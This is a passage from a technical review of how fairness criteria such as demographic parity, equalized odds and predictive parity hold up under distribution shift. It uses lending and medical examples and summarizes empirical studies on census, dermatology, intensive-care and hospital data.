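| FPR | 20% | 33% |
| PPV | 80% | 60% |

The lender could not detect this problem from its selection rates, the only fairness figures it can calculate before the loans fall due. Demographic parity is robust to concept shift because it ignores outcomes, so continuing to satisfy it is not evidence that the model still works.

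*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) notes that some researchers use "concept shift" more broadly, for a change in any conditional distribution, including that of features given outcomes. In its medical example, which fits the narrower sense, the course of an illness can change with new medication or with patients' natural resistance, and the model may have neither as an input.

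### The results together

"Survives" in this table means the difference between the groups is the same in deployment as in training. "Can fail" means the definition of the shift doesn't guarantee this, although the difference may stay the same under a particular shift.

| Shift | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift | Fails unless the changes in base rates follow a set ratio | Survives | Fails unless the odds of a positive outcome change by the same factor in each group |
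| Demographic shift, only in the shares of the protected groups | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Demographic shift in another attribute, such as age | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Covariate shift | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Concept shift | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |
| Compound shift | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

No criterion holds under every shift, so a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing the right one. The last row may be the most important in practice, since most real shifts are compound, according to Barrainkua and colleagues. But a compound shift can be harmless if each of its parts is. For example, Asiaee and Aryan note that their results still hold if the protected groups' shares change at the same time as the base rates.

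### The general conditions for transfer

The type of a real shift isn't given in advance, and a compound shift may not fit any row of the table neatly. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) states conditions that apply to any shift. It treats the setting the data came from, such as a hospital or a year, as an additional variable $S$. $V$ denotes the features the model uses, which may include the group. The symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are those already known.

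| Criterion | Sufficient condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $V \perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid G$ | Each group has the same distribution of features in both settings. |
| Equalized odds | $V \perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid Y,G$ | The ill patients in each group have the same features in both settings, and so do the healthy ones. |
| Equal opportunity | $V \perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid Y=1,G$ | The ill patients in each group have the same features in both settings. |

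Base-rate shift satisfies the condition for equalized odds by definition, because it holds fixed the part of the data that the condition requires to stay the same. Concept shift likewise satisfies the condition for demographic parity. Singh and colleagues give no condition for predictive parity. It would hold if the joint distribution of features and outcome stayed the same within each group, but then only the group sizes could change.

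These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the features could change in ways that cancel out and leave the selection rate unchanged. The conditions also preserve whatever gap the model already has, so they can't replace a fairness constraint.

A causal graph helps to decide whether a condition is plausible. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Schrouff and colleagues, who restate the conditions, use an arrow from $S$ to a variable to show that the variable's distribution given its other causes may differ between the two settings. If there is no such arrow, that distribution is the same in both.

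Singh and colleagues use the example of a flu model in which age is the protected attribute. Age group and exposure to the virus affect whether a person has flu, and flu raises body temperature by an amount that depends on age. The data come from several sites, and one site has more children than another, so the causal graph has an arrow from site to age. It also has an arrow from site to temperature, because clinicians measure temperature at some sites and patients report it themselves at others.

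A model that uses temperature fails the condition for equalized odds, because even among children with flu, recorded temperatures differ between sites due to how they were measured. A model that uses only age and exposure meets the condition, since exposure risk among children with flu has the same distribution at every site. The different age mix does no harm, because equalized odds is assessed separately for each age group. Dropping a feature can therefore make a guarantee transferable, and Singh and colleagues build a method on this idea. In their simulations, though, dropping temperature kept accuracy stable but worsened equalized-odds violations until they also added a fairness constraint.

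The causal direction between features and outcome also matters. Suppose the setting directly affects only the outcome. If the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, this is base-rate shift. Once we know whether a patient is ill, the setting has no further bearing on their symptoms, so equalized odds still holds.

If the features cause the outcome, as income and debt affect whether someone repays a loan, a direct effect of the setting on the outcome produces concept shift. Among people with the same outcome, features are then linked to the setting. For example, people who default when interest rates are low probably have low incomes or large debts, but when rates are high, some people with better finances default as well. Because the defaulters in the two settings have different features, equalized odds can fail. Knowing that "only the outcome rate has changed" is therefore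 not enough to tell whether equalized odds will still hold.

Singh and colleagues note that without outcomes from the deployment population, a developer can test only the condition for demographic parity. That condition involves features and groups, which are usually available as soon as people start using the model. Even so, the developer has little need for the test, because they can compare the selection rates directly. The guarantee for equalized odds depends on how features relate to outcomes in deployment, so until those outcomes arrive the developer has to rely on knowledge of the subject. With some labelled deployment data, the developer can test for each arrow in the causal graph separately. Schrouff and colleagues did this with their skin-condition data and detected a compound shift, in which none of the conditions for transfer held.

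### Do ill patients keep the same features?

The strongest positive result here is that equalized odds still holds after a base-rate shift. This result assumes that the model's inputs for ill patients in each group have the same distribution before and after the shift. A change in how the illness is diagnosed can break this assumption while looking like an ordinary rise in the base rate.

In the table of patients at the start, group B has 200 ill patients among 1,000. Suppose 160 of them have advanced disease and 40 have early disease, and the model flags 90% of the advanced cases and 40% of the early ones. The TPR is then 80%. A screening programme for group B later finds 120 early cases that doctors used to miss and record as healthy. The model flags 40% of these too, as it did before they were diagnosed.

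| Group B | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ill | 200 | 320 |
| Flagged among them | 160 | 208 |
| Recorded as healthy | 800 | 680 |
| Flagged among them | 160 | 112 |
| TPR | 80% | 65% |
| FPR | 20% | 16% |
| Selection rate | 32% | 32% |

The recorded base rate has risen from 20% to 32%. The patients and their features are the same as before and only the recorded outcomes differ, so this is concept shift. Selection rates haven't changed, but the TPR has fallen from 80% to 65%. Group A's TPR is 80%, so equalized odds fails by 15 points. A hospital that mistook this for base-rate shift would expect the TPR to stay at 80%.

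Medical researchers have long known that a test's error rates depend on who takes it. They call the TPR "sensitivity" and one minus the FPR "specificity". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale, such as blood glucose, with a threshold for diagnosis. Measurement error mostly misclassifies people near the threshold, so a population with many borderline cases will have higher error rates than one in which people are either very ill or perfectly well. Sensitivity and specificity stay constant only under special conditions, such as when the test is perfect.

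They simulated this by moving a whole population up or down such a scale. As the disease became rarer, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and each varied by about 30% over the range they tried. They also describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares hospital patients known to be infected with controls from another clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of patients are infected, a positive result is right 78% of the time under the first pair of figures and 50% under the second.

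Reviews of real diagnostic studies show a similar but weaker pattern. Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. Sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with the base rate in eight of the meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity did not change systematically. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, the pooled decrease in specificity was between 0.1% and 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in the base rate. If those are percentage points, a 20-point rise in the base rate would correspond to an FPR 2 to 10 points higher. In another large sample of diagnostic studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that higher base rates were associated with higher sensitivity as well as lower specificity.

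These reviews compare studies of different populations, so they don't show that a change in the base rate by itself alters a test's error rates. Leeflang and colleagues think it more likely that something else, such as the mix of mild and severe cases, affects both. That is still a problem for anyone who assumes base-rate shift, because it suggests that when the base rate changes, the features of ill or healthy people often change too. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Sensitivity rose with the base rate in the simulation but fell in the screening example, because the additional cases were mild. However, 15 of the 23 meta-analyses found no significant effect. Each included only 10 to 39 studies, so some may have missed one, but the assumption of fixed features is probably close enough to the truth for some tests.

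A change in error rates breaks equalized odds only when it differs between groups. If the screening programme had reached both groups equally, and both had the same mix of early and advanced disease, their TPRs would have fallen together. But health services often reach one group before another. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of tissue tests for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, lists patients' other illnesses, along with severity, as a cause of missed cases. A hospital that wants to rely on equalized odds after a rise in illness would therefore need to check, for each group separately, whether the new patients are as sick as the old ones and what other illnesses they have.

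## Shifts created by past decisions and by the model's own decisions

A lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to. If it trains a model on those records and then uses the model to judge every applicant, the training and deployment distributions differ even though the applicants have not changed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. After deployment, the model's decisions can cause further shifts by changing who applies, how people behave and what happens to them.

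### Missing outcomes

Police find weapons only on people they search, and only defendants a judge has released can fail to appear in court. Amsterdam's welfare office likewise drew its training data from past investigations. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies what happens when developers equalize error rates on such data.

Suppose a lender wants equal TPRs, so that its new model approves the same share of would-be repayers in each group. Among those to whom loan officers gave loans in the past, the model approves 80% in both groups. Among those the officers turned away, it approves only 50% in both groups, because the officers looked at much the same features as the model does. The officers had accepted 90% of group A's would-be repayers but only 50% of group B's. The TPRs among all applicants are therefore

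$$\text{A: } 0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.5=0.77 \qquad \text{B: } 0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.5=0.65$$

The lender's records show no gap in TPR, but the true gap is 12 percentage points. Kallus and Zhou call this residual unfairness and express it as the difference between the two groups' changes in TPR from the records to the full population. Here, the TPR falls by 3 points in group A and by 15 in group B, a difference of 12.

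Kallus and Zhou prove that the gap disadvantages group B if the old decisions gave group A more "benefit of the doubt". In the strongest version of this condition, the creditworthy people accepted from group A have lower scores than creditworthy people in that group generally, while those accepted from group B have higher scores. They admit that this is often unrealistic, since a sensible lender picks higher-scoring people from both groups. The result also holds under a weaker condition, that the records overstate the TPR by more in group B than in group A across the range of cutoffs in use. Neither condition is guaranteed to hold. If the officers in the example had accepted the same share of would-be repayers from each group, there would be no gap.

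If the officers decided using only features in the records, selective labels cause covariate shift, and the lender can correct for it with importance weights. For example, if the officers accepted one in four applicants with certain features, each accepted applicant with those features counts four times. The correction requires data on the features of rejected applicants. It fails if the officers also used information that isn't in the records, such as an impression from an interview, because accepted applicants may then be more likely to repay than rejected applicants with the same recorded features.

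Without any assumption about how the officers chose, the records give only a range for the model's true positive rate (TPR). Suppose the officers accepted 500 of 1,000 applicants and 400 of those repaid. The new model would approve 320 of those 400, along with 100 of the 500 people the officers rejected. Depending on which of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the model's TPR could be anywhere from 40% to 84%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that such data also only partly determine the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy.

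Kallus and Zhou also examined New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon and adjusted it so that, among those stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The estimated rate stayed at 11% for white non-Hispanic people but rose to 14–15% for black people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each race and precinct, the people the police stopped were similar in their other features to the people they didn't stop.

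The problem is even worse when a lender checks a model only on the people that model accepts. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the TPR is 100% in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that the measured equal-opportunity gap is then always zero, however unfair the model is.

### When a loan changes the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether a fairness constraint helps the group it is meant to protect. In their model, an applicant with credit score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. A borrower's score rises by $c_+$ after repayment and falls after a default (so $c_-$ is negative), while a rejected applicant's score stays the same. The expected change for a borrower is

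$$\Delta(x)=c_+\,\rho(x)+c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

The change in a group's mean score is the average of $\Delta(x)$ over the group, counting zero for people without a loan. The bank's expected profit has the same form, with a gain from repayment and a loss from default.

In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. In one version, the bank loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan, so it needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. Applicants whose chance of repayment is between two thirds and 80% would benefit on average from loans on which the bank would expect to lose money.

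A constraint that makes the bank lend to those applicants helps their group, but it can also make the bank lend too much. Suppose group A consists of five equal parts with repayment chances of 90%, 75%, 60%, 40% and 20%. In group B, 80% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 60% chance. A bank that maximizes profit lends to 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Under demographic parity, it must lend to the same share of each group, and the most profitable share depends on the groups' sizes.

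| Share of group A receiving loans | Repayment chance of the last fifth added | Change in A's mean score | Demographic parity gives this rate if A's share of applicants is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 | above 67% |
| 40% | 75% | +14.25 | 33% to 67% |
| 60% | 60% | +11.25 | 20% to 33% |
| 80% | 40% | −0.75 | below 20% |

When group A is small, the bank would rather make some bad loans there than give up many good ones in group B. The mean score in group A then falls, although it would have risen without a constraint.

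Liu and colleagues prove that as the selection rate increases, the group's mean score first rises and then falls. Parity does better than profit maximization if it raises the selection rate, but not past the point where the gain in mean score falls back to what profit maximization achieves (about 61% in the example). At a higher rate (78.75% in the example), the loans leave the mean score unchanged, and above that rate they lower it. They also prove that profit maximization never lowers the mean score as long as a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable for the bank than to raise the borrower's expected score.

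Equal opportunity can be less risky than demographic parity. If group A makes up a tenth of the applicants in the example, equal TPRs require lending to about 70% of the group, and its mean score rises by about 5.5 points. But Liu and colleagues also found cases where equal opportunity does harm and demographic parity helps. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if that group already had the higher TPR.

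Liu and colleagues applied the model to US credit scores from 2003. With the four-to-one loss ratio, demographic parity lowered the black group's mean score, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as profit maximization. With a ratio of ten to one, neither constraint lowered it. They used real scores but assumed how repayment and default would change them, and the model covers only one round of lending. They also note that if the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends that group too little, so a constraint is more likely to help.

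Whether scores rise or fall, the next applicants differ from the population the bank used to set its cutoffs, so those cutoffs may no longer select groups at equal rates. People may also stop applying. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model in which a group's future size depends on how many of its current customers stay and how many new ones arrive. In a lending simulation from *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), women gradually stopped applying under equal opportunity, and 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan.

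### When a prediction prevents the outcome

A hospital might use a model to predict which patients will be readmitted, so that nurses can visit them at home. If the visits work, some patients whom the model correctly identified as high-risk avoid readmission, and the records count them as false positives. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that this can break a fairness criterion even if the same kinds of patients keep arriving.

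Suppose "ill" in the table of patients from the start means "readmitted if nobody intervenes". The model satisfies equalized odds. After deployment, nurses visit every flagged patient, and the visits prevent half of the readmissions in both groups.

| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| TPR | 80% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
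| FPR | 20% | 43% | 20% | 27% |
| PPV | 80% | 40% | 50% | 25% |

The FPRs are now 16 points apart, although both groups got the same treatment and it worked equally well in both. The model also looks less accurate because it helped prevent the outcomes it predicted. The visits have caused a concept shift, which is why the selection rates haven't changed.

Mishler and Dalmasso use simulations in which loans help people buy homes. One predictor started with equal predictive values in both groups. As lenders approved more applicants from one group despite negative predictions, more of those applicants became homeowners, so negative predictions were wrong more often in that group. The gap between the groups grew as lending decisions changed more.

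They propose defining the error rates using counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. By that definition, the hospital's model still has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups. It continues to satisfy the criterion no matter how the hospital changes its treatment decisions, provided the patients and their responses to treatment don't change. But nobody can observe what would have happened to a visited patient without the visit. The hospital would have to estimate it from similar patients whom nurses didn't visit, and once nurses visit every flagged patient, there are no such patients, so the outcomes it needs are again missing.

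### Judging a model on the population it creates

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for settings where a model affects the data it is later applied to. Each model $\theta$ has its own deployment distribution, written $\mathcal D(\theta)$. A fairness constraint then has to hold for $\theta$ on $\mathcal D(\theta)$, which developers can't sample until they deploy the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that Liu and colleagues' lending model fits this framework, but lists only a few papers on fairness within the framework.

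Retraining the model on each new population can lead to an equilibrium, where the model is the best one for the population it produces. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which this happens. However, an equilibrium is not necessarily fair. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) cites 2024 research in which the usual penalties for long-term unfairness could fail in performative settings, where the model's decisions change the population. That research proposed other fairness mechanisms for repeated retraining.

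*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending policies that give different weights to fairness and to the lender's losses. On existing data, a higher weight on fairness costs the lender more. After deployment, though, a fairer policy can be at least as good for both sides and better for one. For example, lending to an applicant at the bank's break-even point earns nothing on average now. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. If the bank had refused them at the start, they would still be at break-even.

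They prove that under such conditions, every fairness weight below some positive level is worse than a higher one. The result applies to "Rawlsian" fairness, in which the lender tries to reduce the burden on the worse-off group and never lowers either group's acceptance rate. If the lender instead tries to make the groups equal, the result holds only if its gain in the disadvantaged group also exceeds its loss in the other and the disadvantaged group does not end up ahead. They assume that one score describes each applicant and that the link between score and repayment never changes.

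This is consistent with Liu and colleagues, because a small move away from profit maximization can help borrowers even if full parity would harm them. The lender's gain doesn't prove that borrowers are better off. If the lender's costs depend on how accurate its decisions are, it can benefit from defaults, because people with ruined scores are easier to classify.

### Random decisions

The most direct way to obtain missing outcomes is to accept a random sample of the people the model would reject. Kilbertus and colleagues argued in 2020 that decision-makers need this kind of exploration to avoid worsening bias when they learn from selective labels.

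Exploration can be expensive. Suppose the bank lends to 500 people chosen at random from 10,000 it would have rejected, and 60% of them repay. Because each default loses the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, its net loss equals the earnings from 500 repaid loans. The 200 people who default also lose 150 points each from their credit scores. Exploration can raise ethical problems too, and Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by a coin flip.

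SELLF, a method for selective labels, combines exploration with a second model that predicts the missing outcomes. Errors in those predictions can distort the measured gap between groups. If a lender rejects 30% of group A and 60% of group B, and the second model overestimates repayment among rejected people by 10 points, the estimated repayment rates for the two groups are 3 and 6 points too high, and the estimated gap between them is off by 3 points. SELLF therefore encourages the lender to accept more of the kinds of applicants whose predicted outcomes are uncertain.

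In a simulated lending environment, SELLF reduced the gap in true positive rates to 3 points, compared with 38 for a profit-seeking algorithm. Three fairness methods that measured unfairness only among accepted applicants had gaps of 30 to 41 points. Every algorithm started with resources of 1,000. SELLF's reward was 1,246 and the profit-seeking algorithm's was 1,625, so SELLF gained about 60% less. In a simulation of school admissions, no method met the five-point limit.

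SELLF's guarantee requires that everyone who might be rejected also had some chance of acceptance under earlier policies, and that people respond to decisions in the same way over time. The first requirement may allow some relaxation, because a version that rejected applicants outright when their chance of acceptance was below 25% still kept the lending gap to 5 points. But each algorithm trained on 500,000 simulated steps, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning by deploying a policy may be infeasible when the consequences for people are serious.

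### Aiming for a better end state

Developers can also constrain a decision's later effects on people. Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's mean score while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the lending example, the bank would stop at 40% of group A, or earlier if it reached the limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) takes a similar approach, applying a function $g$ like the one in a Seldonian test to a model's later effects. Both methods need a reliable account of how decisions affect people, which is harder to obtain than records of who repaid.

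In *Simulating Eutopia*, a lender trained for equal opportunity met that criterion early and then behaved much like a profit-maximizer. When trained for equal outcomes instead, the lender closed the wealth gap and kept two thirds of the maximum profit. The result depends on the simulated economy, and a real lender might not accept losing a third of its profit.

A more ambitious goal is to make the groups' base rates equal, which would remove the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) showed how a policy could steer a population towards a long-run state in which the groups respond alike. The 2026 paper points out that such steering relies on treating the groups differently, which some fairness rules are meant to prevent. Applicants who come before the population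 reaches that state would bear the unequal treatment, and many of them may never benefit from the result. The paper proposes a mechanism that uses incentives and doesn't wait for the population to change.

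## Measured failures in census and hospital data

Researchers have tested fairness under real shifts by training a model on one population and measuring its fairness gaps on another. In some experiments they enforced a fairness constraint first, so a larger gap on the second population means that the constraint no longer held. In others they trained an ordinary model that happened to treat groups alike on the original data. Those experiments had no constraint to fail, but a developer who relied on the original measurement would have been just as wrong about the model's fairness on the second population.

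### Constraints that broke in a new place

More than 300 papers on fairness used UCI Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US survey. The task is to predict who earned more than $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Retiring Adult* that about 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than that in 1994. A simple model was therefore more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than overall (85%), which is unusual for groups that have faced discrimination. When Ding and colleagues changed the income threshold, both the fairness gaps and the accuracy lost by closing them changed.

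"Retiring Adult" introduced replacements for the UCI Adult dataset, built from the American Community Survey, which is sent to about 3.5 million US households a year. The new datasets cover every state from 2014 to 2018, and the 2018 income task includes 1,664,500 people.

In one experiment, Ding and colleagues trained a model on a single state and adjusted its cutoffs, using the method of Hardt and colleagues, to enforce demographic parity between racial groups. They then tested it on other people from the same state and on people from the 49 other states. Even when the constraint held in the home state, it could fail elsewhere, and the gap between groups varied substantially from state to state. The gap was just as unpredictable for models without a constraint, and could grow or shrink. Results were similar for equal opportunity and for four other tasks, such as predicting who has a job.

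A fixed model's demographic parity gap depends only on the features of people in each group, so it can change between states only if those features differ. The income task's features include occupation, age and education, and their mix within a racial group can easily vary by state. Some of the variation in the gap may also be noise, because the survey contains few people from some racial groups in some states.

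A small nationwide gap can occur alongside much larger gaps in individual states. Without a constraint, a model trained on the whole country selected white people 17.7 percentage points more often than Black people. Nationwide cutoffs reduced the national gap to 0.3 points. Ding and colleagues also trained a model and set cutoffs separately in each state. Nationwide, these models selected Black people 0.6 points more often than white people, and accuracy was one point higher.

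A fairness constraint can also fail when the training and deployment data come from the same hospital. Schrouff and colleagues used intensive-care records collected between 2001 and 2012 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained a model to predict, from a patient's first 24 hours of data, whether the patient would stay longer than three days. They trained it on 80% of the 17,641 patients in the general units and treated the 10,442 patients in two cardiac units as the deployment population.

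They then adjusted the model's output to enforce equalized odds across four age groups in the general units. In a separate run, they enforced demographic parity instead. The table gives the resulting gaps between age groups in percentage points.

| Gap between age groups | General units, constrained | Cardiac units, unconstrained | Cardiac units, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.001 | 5 | 16 |
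| Accuracy, with equalized odds enforced | 0.8 | 7 | 11.4 |
| Demographic parity | 0.001 | 6.6 | 7.8 |

Enforcing equalized odds on the general units tripled the gap in the cardiac units, so by this measure cardiac patients would have been better off without the constraint. The increase is large compared with the variation between training runs, which was about 1 point without the constraint and 4 points with it. The change in demographic parity is too small to tell apart from that variation.

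The adjustment probably did harm because the model's errors followed a different pattern in the two kinds of unit. In the general units, the unconstrained model was 5 points less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for those under 30. In the cardiac units, it was slightly more accurate for patients aged 45 to 64, so a correction based on the general units would be wrong there. The accuracy gap across all ages was about 7 points in both kinds of unit, so comparing it would not have revealed the difference.

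The test set included only about 1,760 general-unit patients, and chance alone would normally produce a gap of a point or more in a sample that size. The measured gap of 0.001 points probably reflects how closely the adjustment fitted the records it was based on, and the gap among all general-unit patients may have been larger.

### Models that looked fair without a constraint

The skin-condition model from the first section had no fairness constraint. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service, in which doctors diagnose patients from photographs. The model classified each case as one of 26 conditions or "other", and they counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among its top three. They tested it on 1,924 further US cases and 1,843 from Colombia, and later on 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

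| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% (563) | 81.9% (314) | 87.5% (1,434) |
| 30–44 | 88.4% (548) | 80.2% (340) | 77.6% (4,365) |
| 45–64 | 88.9% (619) | 74.7% (419) | 68.4% (8,355) |
| 65–89 | 87.8% (194) | 69.0% (226) | 66.2% (7,401) |
| Largest gap | 1.05 points | 12.86 points | 21.3 points |

(The Colombian data also included 544 children, whom the table leaves out because the US cases were all adults.)

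Schrouff and colleagues trained the model ten times and reported how much the results varied between runs, which doesn't measure the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of patients. A rough calculation from the sample sizes gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points for the Colombian gap and 5 points for the US gap, so the model may already have had an age gap of several points in the United States. Four age groups also give six possible comparisons, and picking the largest difference tends to exaggerate the gap when samples are small. But the margin for the Australian gap is only about 2 points, so chance can't explain the failure in Australia.

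Fairness between the sexes transferred much better. The gap was 1.2 points in the United States, 0.8 in Colombia and 2.3 in Australia and New Zealand. The largest gap between skin types also stayed about the same, at 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia, but this result is less certain because only 53 US patients and 131 Colombian patients had the darkest skin types. Given the 6-point gap, the model looked fair in the United States only if developers checked age and sex but not skin type.

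In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a smaller failure of the same kind with chest X-rays. They trained a model without fairness constraints on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, to recognize X-rays that show no disease. A false positive here is an ill person classified as healthy. The false positive rates for women and men differed by 0.1 points on CheXpert, which was not statistically significant, and by 3.2 points on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston.

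The rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. Yang and colleagues use this example to express the gap after a shift as the original gap plus the difference between the two groups' changes.

### Finding out what changed

Schrouff and colleagues also developed a test to identify which parts of a population have changed. The developer first draws a causal graph from knowledge of the subject. For skin conditions, the graph has arrows from age and sex to the diagnosis, and from all three to the photographs.

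Comparing the two countries' overall rates alone can't show whether eczema has become more common for reasons other than age. Suppose that in both countries, 10% of patients under 60 and 20% of older patients have eczema. If 30% of patients are 60 or older in the first country and 50% are in the second, the overall rates are 13% and 15%, and the whole difference comes from the age mix.

The test removes this effect in three steps:

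1. Train a classifier to guess which dataset a patient comes from, using only the direct causes of the variable being tested. For a diagnosis, these are age and sex.
2. Use the classifier's output to weight the patients so that both datasets have the same mix of those causes.
3. Compare the weighted averages of the variable with a t-test, and repeat the process on many random resamples of the data.

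In the example, each younger patient in the first country would count as 0.71 people and each older patient as 1.67. Both countries would then have a weighted eczema rate of 15%, so the test would find no direct change in the diagnosis. Photographs have too many pixels to compare this way, so the test instead compares the outputs of a model that predicts the skin condition from each photograph.

The researchers checked the test on data where they knew what had changed. When they compared random samples of the US cases, the test falsely detected a change 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the 5% they had aimed for. They then removed some younger acne patients from one sample. The test detected the changes in age and in acne, and correctly found no change in the photographs.

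In the real data, the test found a compound shift in both applications. The Colombian patients had a median age of 44, compared with 40 for the US patients. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories also differed in frequency between Colombian and US patients of the same age and sex, even after a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to account for the number of tests. The number of photographs per case also differed for one common skin growth in women over 65, with three in a typical US case and five in a typical Colombian case, though this comparison involved only 61 US cases and 18 Colombian cases.

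In intensive care, the cardiac patients were older than those in the general units, and 65% of them were men, compared with 50%. Five of 30 types of earlier illness differed in frequency, and so did the treatments. The reason for admission is a likely common cause of these differences, because it affects almost everything about an intensive-care patient, but it was not among the model's inputs.

The test found no direct change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in how often patients had long stays, but this is weak evidence that nothing had changed. A classifier could tell which kind of unit a patient was in with 87% accuracy from their age, sex, illnesses and treatments alone, so the two populations had few comparable patients. With so few, the test could easily miss a real difference, as Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge. It also compares only averages, so a positive result is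 much more informative than a negative one. Its conclusions also depend on the causal graph being right.

Another experiment used more varied training data, adding the Australian and New Zealand cases to the US ones. This roughly doubled the training set and added many more skin cancers. On the Colombian cases, the largest gap between age groups was still 11.4 points. The combined data differed from the Colombian data in new ways, including how common cancers were.

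### Changes over time

Ding and colleagues found that fairness held up much better over time than between states. They trained income models on nationwide data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap stayed almost constant. This was also true of models on which they had enforced demographic parity, whether by changing the data, the training or the cutoffs. Equal opportunity was similarly stable.

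This is good evidence that an enforced constraint can last for several years. But the United States had no recession between 2014 and 2018, and nationwide averages can hide changes within states. Chen, Raab and colleagues looked at states and found that the demographic parity gap could grow over the same period. Ding and colleagues do not explain why their results were more stable over time than across states.

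In a much longer study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) examined 1,739,666 surgical operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, be readmitted or develop pneumonia within 30 days, then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They enforced no fairness constraint, and some models already had large gaps at the start. The table gives the gaps on the 2013 test data, in percentage points. A positive number means a higher rate for Black patients or for women.

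| Predicted outcome | Accuracy, Black minus white | Accuracy, women minus men | TPR, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | +2.0 | +12.5 | +8.6 |
| Readmission | −0.5 | +9.6 | −13.8 |
| Pneumonia | +1.3 | +9.0 | −17.9 |

The accuracy gap between women and men grew for all three outcomes. The gap between Black and white patients grew for pneumonia but stayed stable for readmission. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both racial groups, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients. It had initially been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the gap apparently closed and then reopened with higher accuracy for white patients.

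The starting gaps also depend heavily on the choice of metric. The pneumonia model was more accurate for women than for men. But only 2.3% of patients developed pneumonia, so accuracy mostly reflects how often the model is right about people who stay well. Women had fewer complications than men, and a single cutoff tends to flag fewer people in a lower-risk group. The model therefore raised fewer false alarms for women but missed a larger share of their pneumonia cases.

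Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), would not have revealed this. It summarizes how well a model ranks patients by risk across all cutoffs, but *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out that doctors make decisions at one cutoff. For pneumonia, the difference in AUC between women and men was not statistically significant, although the TPRs differed by 18 points.

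Even the direction of the drift depended on the metric. The accuracy gap for pneumonia grew, while the gap in calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual rates) shrank. The calibration gap shrank because the model's calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the model looked fairer by this measure without improving for either group.

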